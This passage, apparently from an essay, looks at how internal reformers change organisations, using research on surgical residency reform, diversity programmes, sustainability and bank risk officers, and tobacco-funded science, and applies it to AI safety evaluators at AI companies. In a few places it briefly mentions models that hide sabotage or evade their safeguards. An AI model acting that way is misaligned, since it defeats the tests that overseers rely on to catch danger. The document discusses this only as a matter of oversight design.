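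Kellogg recorded 31 such meetings at Advent. Members identified a practical problem with the new system in 61% of them and negotiated a solution in 55%. In 84%, someone offered to help a colleague of another rank. None of this happened in the lunchtime conversations at either hospital, where people from the same team rarely sat together.

Advent was the more prestigious hospital, which might have made it more open to change. But its reformers didn't try out the new system in afternoon meetings that included opponents. The hospital had assigned trainees to teams at random before the reform began, so the reformers hadn't created these meetings by being more determined. Still, the study compares only two hospitals, and Kellogg accepts that she could have missed differences in personality or social skill. She also accepts that supportive directors may have been necessary, since both hospitals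 had them.

Advent's reformers won partly because patient care suffered, which is a little uncomfortable. They kept handing work over and their opponents kept leaving it undone, so the surgeons faced repeated lapses in care. The reformers pointed out that handovers went smoothly wherever the whole team cooperated. They suggested replacing the senior trainees who rotated through the night team with one intern, and after ten and a half months the surgeons agreed. This also weakened the reform, because it spared the most reluctant seniors work they thought beneath them. Bayshore's reformers had suggested the same change, but the surgeons resisted and nobody kept up enough pressure to make them reconsider.

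Like lunch at Bayshore, lunch with other safety researchers may keep the evaluator's spirits up, but she also needs a private meeting with the engineer who installs new models, the person who grants access to the code and a manager who can move the date. People outside safety teams may not know whom to invite. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible AI teams, and only one of the six who replied had heard of one at their company.

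Allies can also change sides. Kellogg (2012), in *Making the Cut*, compared Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun, where the reform failed even though reformers did organise across ranks and were slightly more numerous than at Advent. Opponents associated the new practices with the lower-status reformers, belittled higher-status reformers for adopting them, and then welcomed those people back into their own group. Kellogg thinks this worked because the higher-status reformers already felt insecure in their position.

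At an AI company, for example, employees might keep joking that only people who can't build models worry about testing them. A respected engineer who had supported the evaluator might then drop the subject. He and the company could both still describe him as someone who cares about safety.

### From a small win to a routine

Once she has allies, the evaluator might ask for a single two-day test of one model. Meyerson and Scully recommended small wins of this kind because they take little effort and let a reformer find out who will support her and who will object.

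Ethics staff can find it hard to get even two days for their work. Ali and colleagues' interviewees struggled most visibly with launch dates, which leaders set partly to beat investors' expectations. Product managers controlled the time and the budget. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Teams often asked for advice after training a model and just before releasing it, when changes were most disruptive. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

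This pressure encourages reformers to ask for changes that don't delay anyone. Some interviewees concentrated on automated tools that were as easy as possible for product teams to use. Such tools may be well worth having, but reformers who judge their work by how many of their requests are accepted will learn to make requests that nobody minds.

The 2024 review found that researchers have mostly studied wins of this size. Alt (2024), in *Driving change from within*, a brief on the review, calls them significant but isolated. The University of Groningen's *Catalyzing Change from Within* (2024) says it is still unclear whether they add up to something bigger or fade away, but gives one example of wins that spread. In the mid-1990s, employee activists around Minneapolis campaigned at 24 organisations for benefits for same-sex partners, borrowing one another's methods and learning from earlier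 attempts. Safety staff at rival AI companies could do something similar if they were free to share what they learned.

A change that an evaluator wins inside a company lasts only if people keep following it without the evaluator having to ask. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every product, and a committee had to approve any product that seemed sensitive. They mostly liked this arrangement. Many others worked at companies with nothing so formal, and they pointed to security and privacy checks as the model to follow.

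But once a test is routine, people start aiming to pass it. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring whether a model treated different groups fairly, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%. There was often no good answer, and any number would have given the engineers a target and a reason to stop thinking about fairness once they reached it.

Ali and colleagues call the larger problem "means–ends decoupling", a term from the organisational researchers Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. It means that an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy has little connection with its intended result. This is harder to spot than a policy that nobody follows, because the records are genuine. The evaluator's company could test every model before employees use it, keep a complete file on each test, and still have no way of catching a model that hides sabotage.

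An organisation can also avoid finding out whether its new routine works. The directors at Advent and Bayshore didn't make trainees record their hours, because the accrediting body could have demanded to see the records. They relied on what senior trainees told them, and some of those trainees opposed the change.

### When leaders and budgets change

A new manager will eventually ask what the test is for. If the evaluator got it approved by promising fewer broken builds, that will be the reason on record, and the manager may reasonably cut the test once builds stop breaking. Kellogg cites earlier research that found something similar in personnel departments, where managers introduced programmes in response to new laws but came to justify them on economic grounds. That justification can help a programme survive for a while, but it leaves little reason to keep the programme once the economic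 benefit ends.

A reorganisation could undo much of the ethics workers' work without anybody deciding to end it, because they had little formal authority and depended on relationships they had built one person at a time. Technology companies reorganise often, partly because they like to move people quickly to whatever seems most promising. James, an intern, had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what people had tried before him.

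An officer with the formal power to stop a decision would be less exposed to this. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work more seriously, especially if it included fines, though some feared that a single rule for every company would fit badly. Outside rules aren't enough on their own, since interns' handovers at Bayshore hadn't changed by the end of the study.

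Where a reform depends on one person, that person takes most of the risk. Companies judged people on launches and product metrics, so those who did ethics work could miss out on promotion. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, whom they call Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would in effect have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. The study found that women and people of colour often felt more obliged to speak up, and some colleagues were more hostile to them when they did. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, the Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had become a public dispute.

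Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also reported stress, and some left their organisations within about a year. When the person who cares most about a reform leaves, the reform usually passes to someone who cares less about it or has other work, which may weaken it more than any argument with management.

Both sets of interviews are now old, and an evaluator in 2026 probably has a better-defined role than Dave had. But she still works with launch dates, product targets and frequent reorganisations, so she may well recognise his problems. It is also hard to know how typical the interviewees were. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or may have had the least to fear.

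### The trouble with studying winners

Advent had frequent, spirited lunchtime conversations before it succeeded, but Bayshore had them too and failed. Someone who had studied only Advent might have credited its success to these conversations. Kellogg criticises earlier research on the private spaces where protest movements organise for describing successful movements without checking whether failed ones also had such spaces.

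Advice to insiders is unreliable when it is based only on people who succeeded. Suppose 100 employees argue that their cause is good for business, and ten succeed for unrelated reasons. A researcher who interviews those ten will find that all of them made this argument, and may recommend it to everyone else. The other 90 could have shown that the argument often fails, but many will have given up or left.

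Some accounts of success also measure activity instead of results. Alt and colleagues praise a programme at Swisscom, a telecoms company, that gives employees with an idea a small budget, coaching and a fifth of their working time for two months. It has produced 26 finished projects, 10 spin-offs and a community of 4,000 people. We can't tell from these figures how much social good the projects did, or which of them would have happened without the programme.

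The review acknowledges much of this, and calls for research that takes the people who block change as seriously as the people who attempt it. There are many cases of blocked change. According to the Erb Institute's summary, 95% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have publicly committed to social action, but most corporate efforts have been "symbolic and peripheral". Advent was also unusual among the hospitals. Kellogg cites a national study which found that interns' hours met the new limit at only a third of general surgery programmes in the first year.

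A fair study of safety staff would list every request they made in a given year, including those they later dropped, and count how many changed what the company did with a model.

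## When sustainability, risk and compliance officers change results

Researchers have come closest to this kind of count by studying employees in formal posts, such as diversity managers, sustainability officers and bank risk officers. These posts have start dates, and many companies report figures on their staff or finances every year, so researchers can compare results with and without an officer and count failures as well as successes.

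These studies have a different weakness, because companies usually decide for themselves whether to create the post. A company may appoint a sustainability officer when it was already planning to clean up its factories, which would make the officer look more effective than she is. It may also appoint one when it knows a scandal is coming, which would make her look less effective.

### Diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces

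The most thorough of these studies is about who becomes a manager. Larger private employers in the United States must report the race and sex of their employees in nine broad job categories to the federal government each year. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined these reports for 1971 to 2002 with a survey that asked 708 workplaces when they had adopted each of seven diversity programmes.

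Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for results. An affirmative action plan sets targets for employing women and minorities, and federal rules require employers to put an employee in charge of it. Some employers appointed full-time diversity staff, and some set up a committee drawn from different departments. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity in their performance reviews were meant to make managers less biased. Networking and mentoring programmes were meant to give women and minorities better contacts.

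Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself in other years, so lasting differences between employers, such as industry or location, don't affect the comparison. They also adjusted for changes that affected every workplace in the same year, and for other things that change over time, including the size of the workforce, lawsuits and the mix of people in lower jobs.

Their model estimates changes in odds, the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who don't. A diversity committee raised the odds that a manager was a black woman by 27%. In the average workplace that set one up, black women held 1.4% of management jobs, so an increase of that size would bring their share to roughly 1.8%.

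The table shows each group's share of management jobs when employers adopted a programme, and the estimated share with the programme in place. "No clear change" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
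| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | No clear change | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | 1.7% → 2.1% | No clear change |
| Networking | 19.3% → 20.6% | No clear change | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | No clear change | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | 1.7% → 1.6% | No clear change |

The programmes that made somebody responsible did best overall, though the gains were small. Committees did particularly well and needed no extra staff. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may work by getting people from different parts of the organisation to take responsibility for the goal, which would fit what Kellogg saw when surgical teams met across ranks. But by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, while only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

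Training did more for white women where somebody was also responsible for diversity. It also worked better at companies with federal contracts, which required them to follow affirmative action rules. After training began at those companies, the odds rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men. At companies without federal contracts, the odds fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women.

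Federal compliance reviews increased diversity, but signing a federal contract didn't by itself, even though it made the employer subject to the rules. Only about a third of the contractors ever had a review. After one, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits raised the odds by about 15% for white women and by smaller amounts for black women and black men.

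Targets seem to help even when employers miss them. Kalev and colleagues cite earlier research by Jonathan Leonard on 3,091 federal contractors. The contractors set wildly optimistic hiring goals and almost none met them, but the goals still had a positive effect on hiring.

The main doubt about the study is whether something else caused both the programme and the promotions. An employer that expects a lawsuit might set up a committee and promote more women in the same year. Kalev and colleagues checked for anything unusual two or three years before each programme began, and their results barely changed. The results also held when they looked only at employers that adopted a given programme at some point. These checks can't rule out a new chief executive who creates a committee and starts promoting women at the same time.

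The federal reports also put every manager above first-line supervisor in one category, so a promotion to the lowest rank in that category counts as much as the appointment of a vice-president. Employers could also have relabelled ordinary jobs as management. Kalev and colleagues got the same results after removing the few workplaces with sudden jumps, which makes relabelling less of a worry.

Other research on diversity programmes is more pessimistic. *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, a review essay by Plitmann, describes their apparent failure as a central finding of research on how organisations respond to discrimination law. Kalev and colleagues partly agree. They think employers may adopt these programmes for appearances or to protect themselves in court, where judges often accept them as signs of good faith. But a committee set up for legal protection might still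 help people get promoted.

### Sustainability officers at large companies

A sustainability officer's work is harder to evaluate because no single figure measures how well a company treats society and the environment. In *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, Fu, Tang and Chen (2020) studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014 and measured responsible and irresponsible conduct separately. This is sensible because the same company can do both, for example by paying for a school while polluting a river.

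Fu and colleagues found that companies with a chief sustainability officer engaged in more socially responsible activity and less irresponsible activity. They had expected the effect on irresponsible activity to be stronger, and the data largely supported this. They argue that the officer draws senior managers' limited attention to social issues, and that managers respond more to a problem that could embarrass them than to a chance to do good. The effects were stronger where the board had a sustainability committee and in industries with a reputation for causing harm.

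If the same is true of AI, a safety officer would have more success stopping a bad launch than persuading the company to fund research that nobody is demanding. That is somewhat encouraging, but stopping a launch depends on managers seeing it as a problem.

Few companies had a chief sustainability officer at the time. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that the number of S&P 500 companies with one rose from 25 in 2004 to 90 in 2014. The companies that had one were therefore probably unrepresentative.

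Research suggests that chief executives often create the post in response to other companies. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, argue that chief executives compete for the approval of customers, investors and others, so they see a rival's good behaviour as a threat. *Out of character* (2020), a study of Fortune 500 companies, found that other companies were more likely to copy a new social responsibility post when a politically conservative chief executive had created it.

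This imitation makes the results harder to interpret. If a company creates the post only because a rival has one, it probably wasn't already planning to reform, so the officer is more likely to have caused any improvement. But competition with that rival could also have led the company to behave better without an officer.

*The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* (Peters, Sanchez and Romi, 2018) reports less favourable results. Companies' sustainability performance after appointing an officer suggests that creating the post may be more symbolic than substantive.

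The disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure conduct. Social responsibility scores often rely on what companies publish and what journalists report. An officer who writes better reports can raise such a score without changing anything at a factory, so measuring how many tonnes of a toxic chemical the factory releases would be a better test.

Regulation could also explain why the post works in some places and not in others. *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?* (Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi, 2019) examines whether regulatory pressure changes the link between having a sustainability officer and environmental performance. It focuses on highly polluting industries, where companies are under strong pressure to repair environmental damage and comply with the law.

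Regulation might make a sustainability officer more effective. Suppose she wants a factory manager to install a filter that costs $2 million. If a regulator can impose a $5 million fine, she only has to explain the fine. Without that threat, she has to persuade the manager to spend $2 million of his budget to protect people who live downwind, when his bonus may depend on production.

### How five companies turned climate change into ordinary business

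Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg followed five large Australian corporations from 2005 to 2015 and saw climate commitments fade back into business as usual, which statistics on appointments can't show. Their summary of the study, *We can’t rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (LSE Business Review, 2018), divides the process into three stages.

They call the first stage framing. Senior executives presented climate change as a strategic issue for the business. They talked about innovation, leadership and opportunities that would benefit everyone, and avoided talking about regulation or sacrifice. This let a large company take up the subject at all, but it excluded the idea that the company might have to do less of something profitable.

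In the second stage, localising, managers turned the executives' language into projects. They cut energy use, launched "green" products and encouraged employees to get involved. To defend these projects, they measured their benefits to the company, such as money saved on energy, sales of the new products and staff satisfaction.

In the last stage, normalising, other managers, shareholders, journalists and politicians criticised the climate work, and the compromise between it and profit broke down. Some companies had worse results or a new chief executive who wanted to return to the core business. Australia's government also abolished its carbon tax in 2014, which removed one financial reason to cut emissions. Companies then brought their climate work back into line with shareholder value, or folded it into vaguer programmes on "sustainability" and "resilience".

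The measurements in the second stage probably made the third stage easier. Like the evaluator's test that was meant to prevent broken builds, the projects lost their official purpose once they stopped being profitable, even at companies whose leaders had publicly called climate change a serious problem.

Five cases can't show how common this is. All five companies also went through the same political reversal, so it is hard to know how many of the commitments would have survived under a different government. Wright and Nyberg concluded that governments should regulate the extraction and use of fossil fuels instead of relying on companies to restrain themselves. Their study is good evidence that voluntary commitments can collapse, but it didn't test whether regulation would have done better.

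### Two findings about bank risk officers

Bank risk officers are perhaps the closest match to AI safety staff, because their job is to prevent rare disasters at companies that make money by taking risks. Two large studies of American banks seem to conflict on whether risk officers succeed.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, gathered information by hand on how the 74 largest listed banks organised risk management and combined it into an index of how strong and independent the risk function was. A bank scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, that officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's, or the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

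Ellul and Yerramilli then used the financial crisis as a test. They found that banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later collapsed, and traded less in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. These banks also had less downside risk in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, banks with higher scores had lower overall risk, even after accounting for size, profits, the chief executive's incentives and lasting differences between banks.

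The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extends the data to cover 1995 to 2010. It found that banks with a stronger risk function in one year had lower tail risk afterwards, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses. These banks also earned a higher return on their assets, so caution doesn't seem to have cost them much.

The main weakness is that caution may lead a bank both to build a strong risk department and to invest more safely. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in caution, but not the effect of a bank becoming more cautious and then making both changes. The index also combines several things, so the overall result can't show whether pay, rank or the board committee mattered most.

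*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines what happened after banks appointed chief risk officers. Many did so in the early 2000s, when new rules encouraged banks to show that they took risk seriously. The study covered the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, the lead author's employer. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, such as privately negotiated swaps and credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

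JP Morgan's credit derivatives covered more than twenty times as much debt in 2008 as in 2002, the year the bank promoted a chief risk officer. This increase is poor evidence on its own, because the whole market for credit derivatives was growing very fast at the time.

Better evidence is that banks with a chief risk officer did not use more of the older, safer derivatives, such as futures. If banks had simply appointed risk officers while expanding, they would probably have bought more of everything. But a bank that had already decided to move into complicated new derivatives might have hired a risk officer to manage them, which would produce the same pattern.

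Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that risk officers had come to aim for the highest risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. They had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a crash, and responded by presenting themselves as people who could increase profits.

A hypothetical example shows the danger. Trade A earns $5 million every year, and the bank's model gives it a risk score of 10. Trade B earns $8 million in a normal year and has a risk score of 8, because the model leaves out a crisis that happens about once in 50 years and costs $200 million. The risk officer recommends B because it earns $1 million per unit of measured risk, while A earns $0.5 million. But over 50 years with one crisis, B earns 49 × 8 − 200 = $192 million while A earns $250 million, and B's crisis loss could bankrupt the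 bank.

Dobbin and the other researchers call the second explanation "organizational licensing". Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, the managers of its trading desks felt less need to police themselves. This could happen even if the officer did everything right. An AI engineer who knows that forty colleagues are testing for dangerous capabilities may worry less about what he is building.

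The two studies can be reconciled because one measured the strength of a bank's whole risk function and the other measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer. Suppose 100 banks appoint one. Eighty give the officer a title and little else, and their holdings of risky derivatives rise by 10%. The other 20 also give the officer high pay and an expert board committee to report to, and their holdings fall by 10%. The average change is a 6% rise, so a study of appointments would link risk officers to more risk, while a study of the strength of risk controls would link the strongest controls to less risk.

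That can't be the whole explanation, because in Pernell's account banks gave their new risk officers a lot more power. Power helps an officer do whatever she is trying to do, whether that is refusing a trade to avoid a disaster or approving one to get the best risk-adjusted return. Selection could also have distorted either result. Ellul and Yerramilli's high-scoring banks traded fewer derivatives, so some conflict between the studies probably remains.

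Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian risk officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better.

### The conditions that seem to matter

The best-supported condition for changing results is that a particular person or group is responsible for them. Kalev and colleagues found this across three kinds of programme over three decades. Many employers instead chose training, which is meant to improve everyone's behaviour but makes no one responsible for the result.

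Authority also matters, but the evidence on it is more mixed. Ellul and Yerramilli found evidence that a risk officer with high rank and pay helps, while Pernell and colleagues found that a senior post can coincide with more risk. The diversity committees did well without any obvious power to overrule anyone, perhaps because their members already worked in the departments that had to change and so had less need to give orders.

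Reporting to the board probably helps. Sustainability officers were more effective where the board had a sustainability committee, and Ellul and Yerramilli's index included an active risk committee. *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, found that banks performed significantly better when their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept. But a board that takes a subject seriously may also choose a better officer and give her more money, so the better results may come from the board's attitude rather than the reporting line.

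Outside regulation seems to work mainly when somebody checks. American employers that went through an affirmative action compliance review did better, but those that were only subject to the rules did not. Checking only that a company has appointed an officer may not be enough. Bank regulations in the early 2000s encouraged banks to appoint risk officers, which an outsider could easily verify, but many of the banks then took more of the risk that the rules were supposed to limit.

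The officer also needs a measured outcome that is close to the goal. For a diversity committee, the share of managers who are black women is such a measure. Savings on energy bills are a much less direct measure of effects on the climate, and risk-adjusted profit can improve while a disaster becomes more likely. An AI company that judges its safety team by how quickly it clears new models is measuring the team's usefulness to the product schedule, and the team could improve on that measure every year while the models became more dangerous.

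None of these studies randomly assigned officers to companies, so the conditions are plausible but unproven. They may also depend on one another. Measuring an outcome does little good if nobody has the authority to act on the results, and an officer with that authority may use it badly if her employer measures the wrong thing.

### Why AI companies are a difficult comparison

The most serious difference is that the worst harms from AI would be very rare. Kalev and colleagues had more than 16,000 yearly observations of an outcome that changed a little every year. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare banks in a real crisis, but before 2007 a bank with poor risk controls might have looked healthy.

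Suppose ten frontier AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a superb safety officer would cut a company's chance to 0.5%. Over five years, the chance that none of the ten causes a catastrophe is about 61% without such officers and 78% with them. Most likely, there is no catastrophe in either case, and a researcher looking at the record could not tell whether the officers had made any difference. These figures are invented, but lower risks would make the officers' effect even harder to detect.

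Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as a model that evades its safeguards or a thief who gets into the company's systems. This would be worthwhile, but it assumes that whatever prevents small failures also prevents large ones. Risk managers at banks were good at measuring ordinary losses, but that didn't protect the banks from an extreme one.

People also don't agree on how to measure harm from AI. American employers risked trouble if they used their own definition of a manager in their federal reports, whereas AI companies write many of their own tests and choose the thresholds. Even an honest company may not know whether a better score on one of its tests means a catastrophe is less likely. A researcher who wanted to repeat the diversity study at AI companies would first have to persuade them all to report the same measures.

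Another difference is who a mistake harms. When a bank collapses, its shareholders lose their money, so a selfish chief executive has some reason to listen to the risk officer. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the company. In this respect safety staff are more like sustainability officers, who also ask their employer to spend money protecting strangers. The bank studies may therefore lead readers to overestimate what an AI company's risk officer could achieve without regulation.

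Some founders of AI companies share their safety staff's fears. Most diversity managers and sustainability officers have to get their employer interested in a cause it didn't start with. A safety officer whose chief executive has worried about AI catastrophes for years doesn't have to do this, and may get more money and attention than a sustainability officer would.

But founders who share the concern can still believe that their company must stay ahead of less careful rivals. They may then want safety staff to find the fastest acceptable way to build the next model, which is close to asking a bank's risk officer for the best risk-adjusted return. Licensing could also be stronger at such a company, because employees who all believe they work for the careful company have one more reason to assume that somebody else has checked.

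## What happened to scientists who advised or worked for harmful industries

Sustainability and risk officers are supposed to change what their employer does, whereas many scientists who accept an industry's money only want to do good research. They can succeed at that while the industry uses them to mislead the public. A company can do this without anyone falsifying a result. It can fund honest research on questions that don't threaten it, withhold unwelcome findings, and mention the scientists' names whenever someone asks whether its product is safe. Self-interest may also bias a scientist's judgement, but these methods work even when it doesn't.

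Cigarette makers did all of this for decades. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of internal documents, so researchers know far more about their intentions than about those of most companies.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

After an influential paper linked smoking to cancer in 1953, American tobacco companies set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund research on smoking and health. A public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran it for the first few years. According to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996), the firm wrote in a 1954 memo that the underlying purpose of any activity at that stage should be "reassurance of the public".

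The Council looked, and in many ways behaved, like a respectable charity. A scientific advisory board of well-known researchers reviewed most applications, and grantees were free to publish what they found. By 1994 the Council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. The few board members who talked to Science insisted that the companies never interfered. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who had served for ten years, said nobody had ever put undue pressure on him.

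He was probably telling the truth, because the companies had little reason to interfere. Most of the grants went to basic biology, such as how genes can cause cancer or how cells receive signals, and had no obvious connection with smoking. In a survey of the Council's grantees, only about one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

The money did pay for good science. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, used a Council grant to study cancer genes in the mid-1980s, when his laboratory was deeply in debt. Council grants were also easier to get than public ones. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (Wolinsky, 1985) reported that the Council funded about 40% of its applicants, compared with 20% in many parts of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

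In return, the industry could say it was still looking for the truth. Joseph Cullen, the deputy director of the National Cancer Institute, told Wolinsky that tobacco companies gained even from unfavourable findings. Each study led to more studies, so the companies could keep saying that major questions remained unanswered. Joanne Luoto, who directed the US Office of Smoking and Health, thought the public wouldn't distinguish research on the molecular biology of cancer from research on whether cigarettes cause it. She expected people to hear only that scientists were still working on the problem.

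In a 1990 letter, the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds cited the Council for Tobacco Research to answer ten- and eleven-year-olds at a New York school who had written to it about the dangers of smoking. The company told their principal that the industry had set up the Council in a sincere attempt to find out what harm smoking might do, and that despite all the research, scientists still didn't know what caused the diseases linked to smoking.

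The Council's president, James Glenn, used scientists' names in much the same way when he testified to Congress in 1994 that three of its grantees had gone on to win Nobel Prizes. One of them, Varmus, said he had never wanted the industry to lay claim to him. Another, Baruj Benacerraf, said there was no evidence that he had personally received any of the money, which had gone to members of his department. Tobacco companies also named the Council's advisers and grantees in their defense when families sued over smokers' deaths. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the Council had exploited researchers' reputations but had not interfered in their research, and the hospital stopped its staff from taking Council money.

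Scientists who were free to publish still couldn't control how the Council described their work. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist, published a Council-funded study in 1979 that found more heart disease among smokers. The Council put out a press release saying that he hadn't suggested smoking was the cause, and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". Friedman told Wolinsky in 1985 that the Council had never tried to influence his group's results, but he told Science in 1996 that the press release was inappropriate and that he would find it hard to accept the Council's money again.

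### What the advisers believed

Kenneth Warner, a health economist at the University of Michigan, noticed that the tobacco industry's scientific advisory board had never publicly disagreed with the industry's claim that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. So he asked its 13 members whether they thought smoking caused lung cancer. *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) reported that only four replied, despite repeated opportunities, and all four said yes. Two others had already said so in their scientific publications.

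That left seven who weren't on record. Their silence doesn't show that they doubted the link, and it would be surprising if many did. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed scientists with Council grants for *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (1991) and found that the vast majority believed smoking caused a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of those surveyed strongly believed smoking caused most lung-cancer deaths.

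The industry therefore depended on scientists who mostly thought its position was false. It needed the public to believe that serious scientists were undecided, and a joint letter from these 13, whom the industry itself had endorsed, could have damaged that belief. Warner pointed out that members of a similar body in Australia had taken a strong public stand against the industry's claim. The American board members may have felt that their job was only to pick the best applications. They seem to have done that well, but their private opinion of cigarettes did not help smokers.

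Some of the Council's scientists also supported the industry in public. At least nine researchers who had received Council money, including its scientific director, Sheldon Sommers, presented statements at congressional hearings on cigarette labels in 1983. Sommers testified that science had not established smoking as a cause of cancer, heart disease or emphysema. He told Wolinsky that he was not a propagandist and didn't care what happened to the tobacco industry, and he may well have been sincere.

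### Projects that lawyers chose

Tobacco companies and their lawyers bypassed the advisory board of the Council for Tobacco Research when they selected research that could affect a lawsuit. Between 1966 and 1991, the Council spent about $18 million on 139 of these "special projects". Ernest Pepples, a senior lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that the industry designed some of these projects to find scientists and doctors who might testify for it in court or before legislators.

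In 1992 a federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, found that the tobacco industry's ordinary grants were generally unrelated to the main health questions about smoking, while its special projects were directly relevant to them. He concluded that the industry put lawyers in charge of the special projects because it hoped to keep bad results secret by treating them as confidential legal advice.

A scientist could apparently be part of this without knowing it. Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist, received $5.8 million in special-project money, more than anyone else. He told Science that his work was entirely independent and that he had not known until recently that lawyers were involved.

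When evidence emerged in the 1980s that secondhand smoke was dangerous, three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded some projects reviewed by outside scientists and others reviewed by tobacco executives. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, outside scientists reviewed $11.2 million worth of projects from 1989 to 1993, and 70% of these projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed another $4.0 million worth, and almost two-thirds of those projects were about tobacco smoke. The outside scientists were therefore mostly choosing among studies that helped draw attention to other causes of indoor air pollution.

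Some companies withheld results. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and its American executives decided which findings to release. Some of the unpublished studies suggested that the smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. Bero also describes a Japanese study that an American tobacco law firm managed and an industry consultant published under his name alone. Eiji Yano, a Japanese scientist who had worked on the study, didn't know about the article until other researchers found the story in the industry's documents. He still had the original data, and when he analysed all of it, the article's conclusion no longer held.

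The industry's 1998 settlement with American states dissolved both the Council and the Center. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a 2006 court ruling banned American tobacco companies from re-creating them.

### How far sponsorship shifts conclusions

These stories may be the worst examples that critics found in millions of pages, so a count is useful. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles. Of these, 39 concluded that breathing other people's smoke wasn't harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39.

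Barnes and Bero then checked whether other factors, such as an article's quality, topic, year, or whether it had been peer reviewed, could explain the pattern. Only a tie to the industry made a clear difference, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

The ratio of 88.4 compares odds, so it doesn't mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to find passive smoking harmless. If one in eight independent reviews found it harmless, the odds would be 1 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives about 12.6 to 1, so about 93% of the industry-affiliated reviews would find it harmless, roughly seven times the share of independent reviews. The interval is wide because the sample is small, but even its lower end would mean about 70%.

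The result can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could have paid scientists who already doubted the danger. This hardly matters to a legislator reading the reviews, since either way the industry's money would have put more doubt in front of her than the evidence justified. It matters more to a scientist considering the money, because she may keep all her opinions and still have been chosen only because the company liked them.

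Research in medicine is broader and found a much smaller effect of sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind these papers at more than 8,000. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

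Cochrane rated its evidence on results as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low. The sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks for bias, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. So the difference must come from something these checks don't cover. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival or fund only trials it expects to succeed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Funding only promising trials is fairly innocent, and it probably explains part of these newer figures too.

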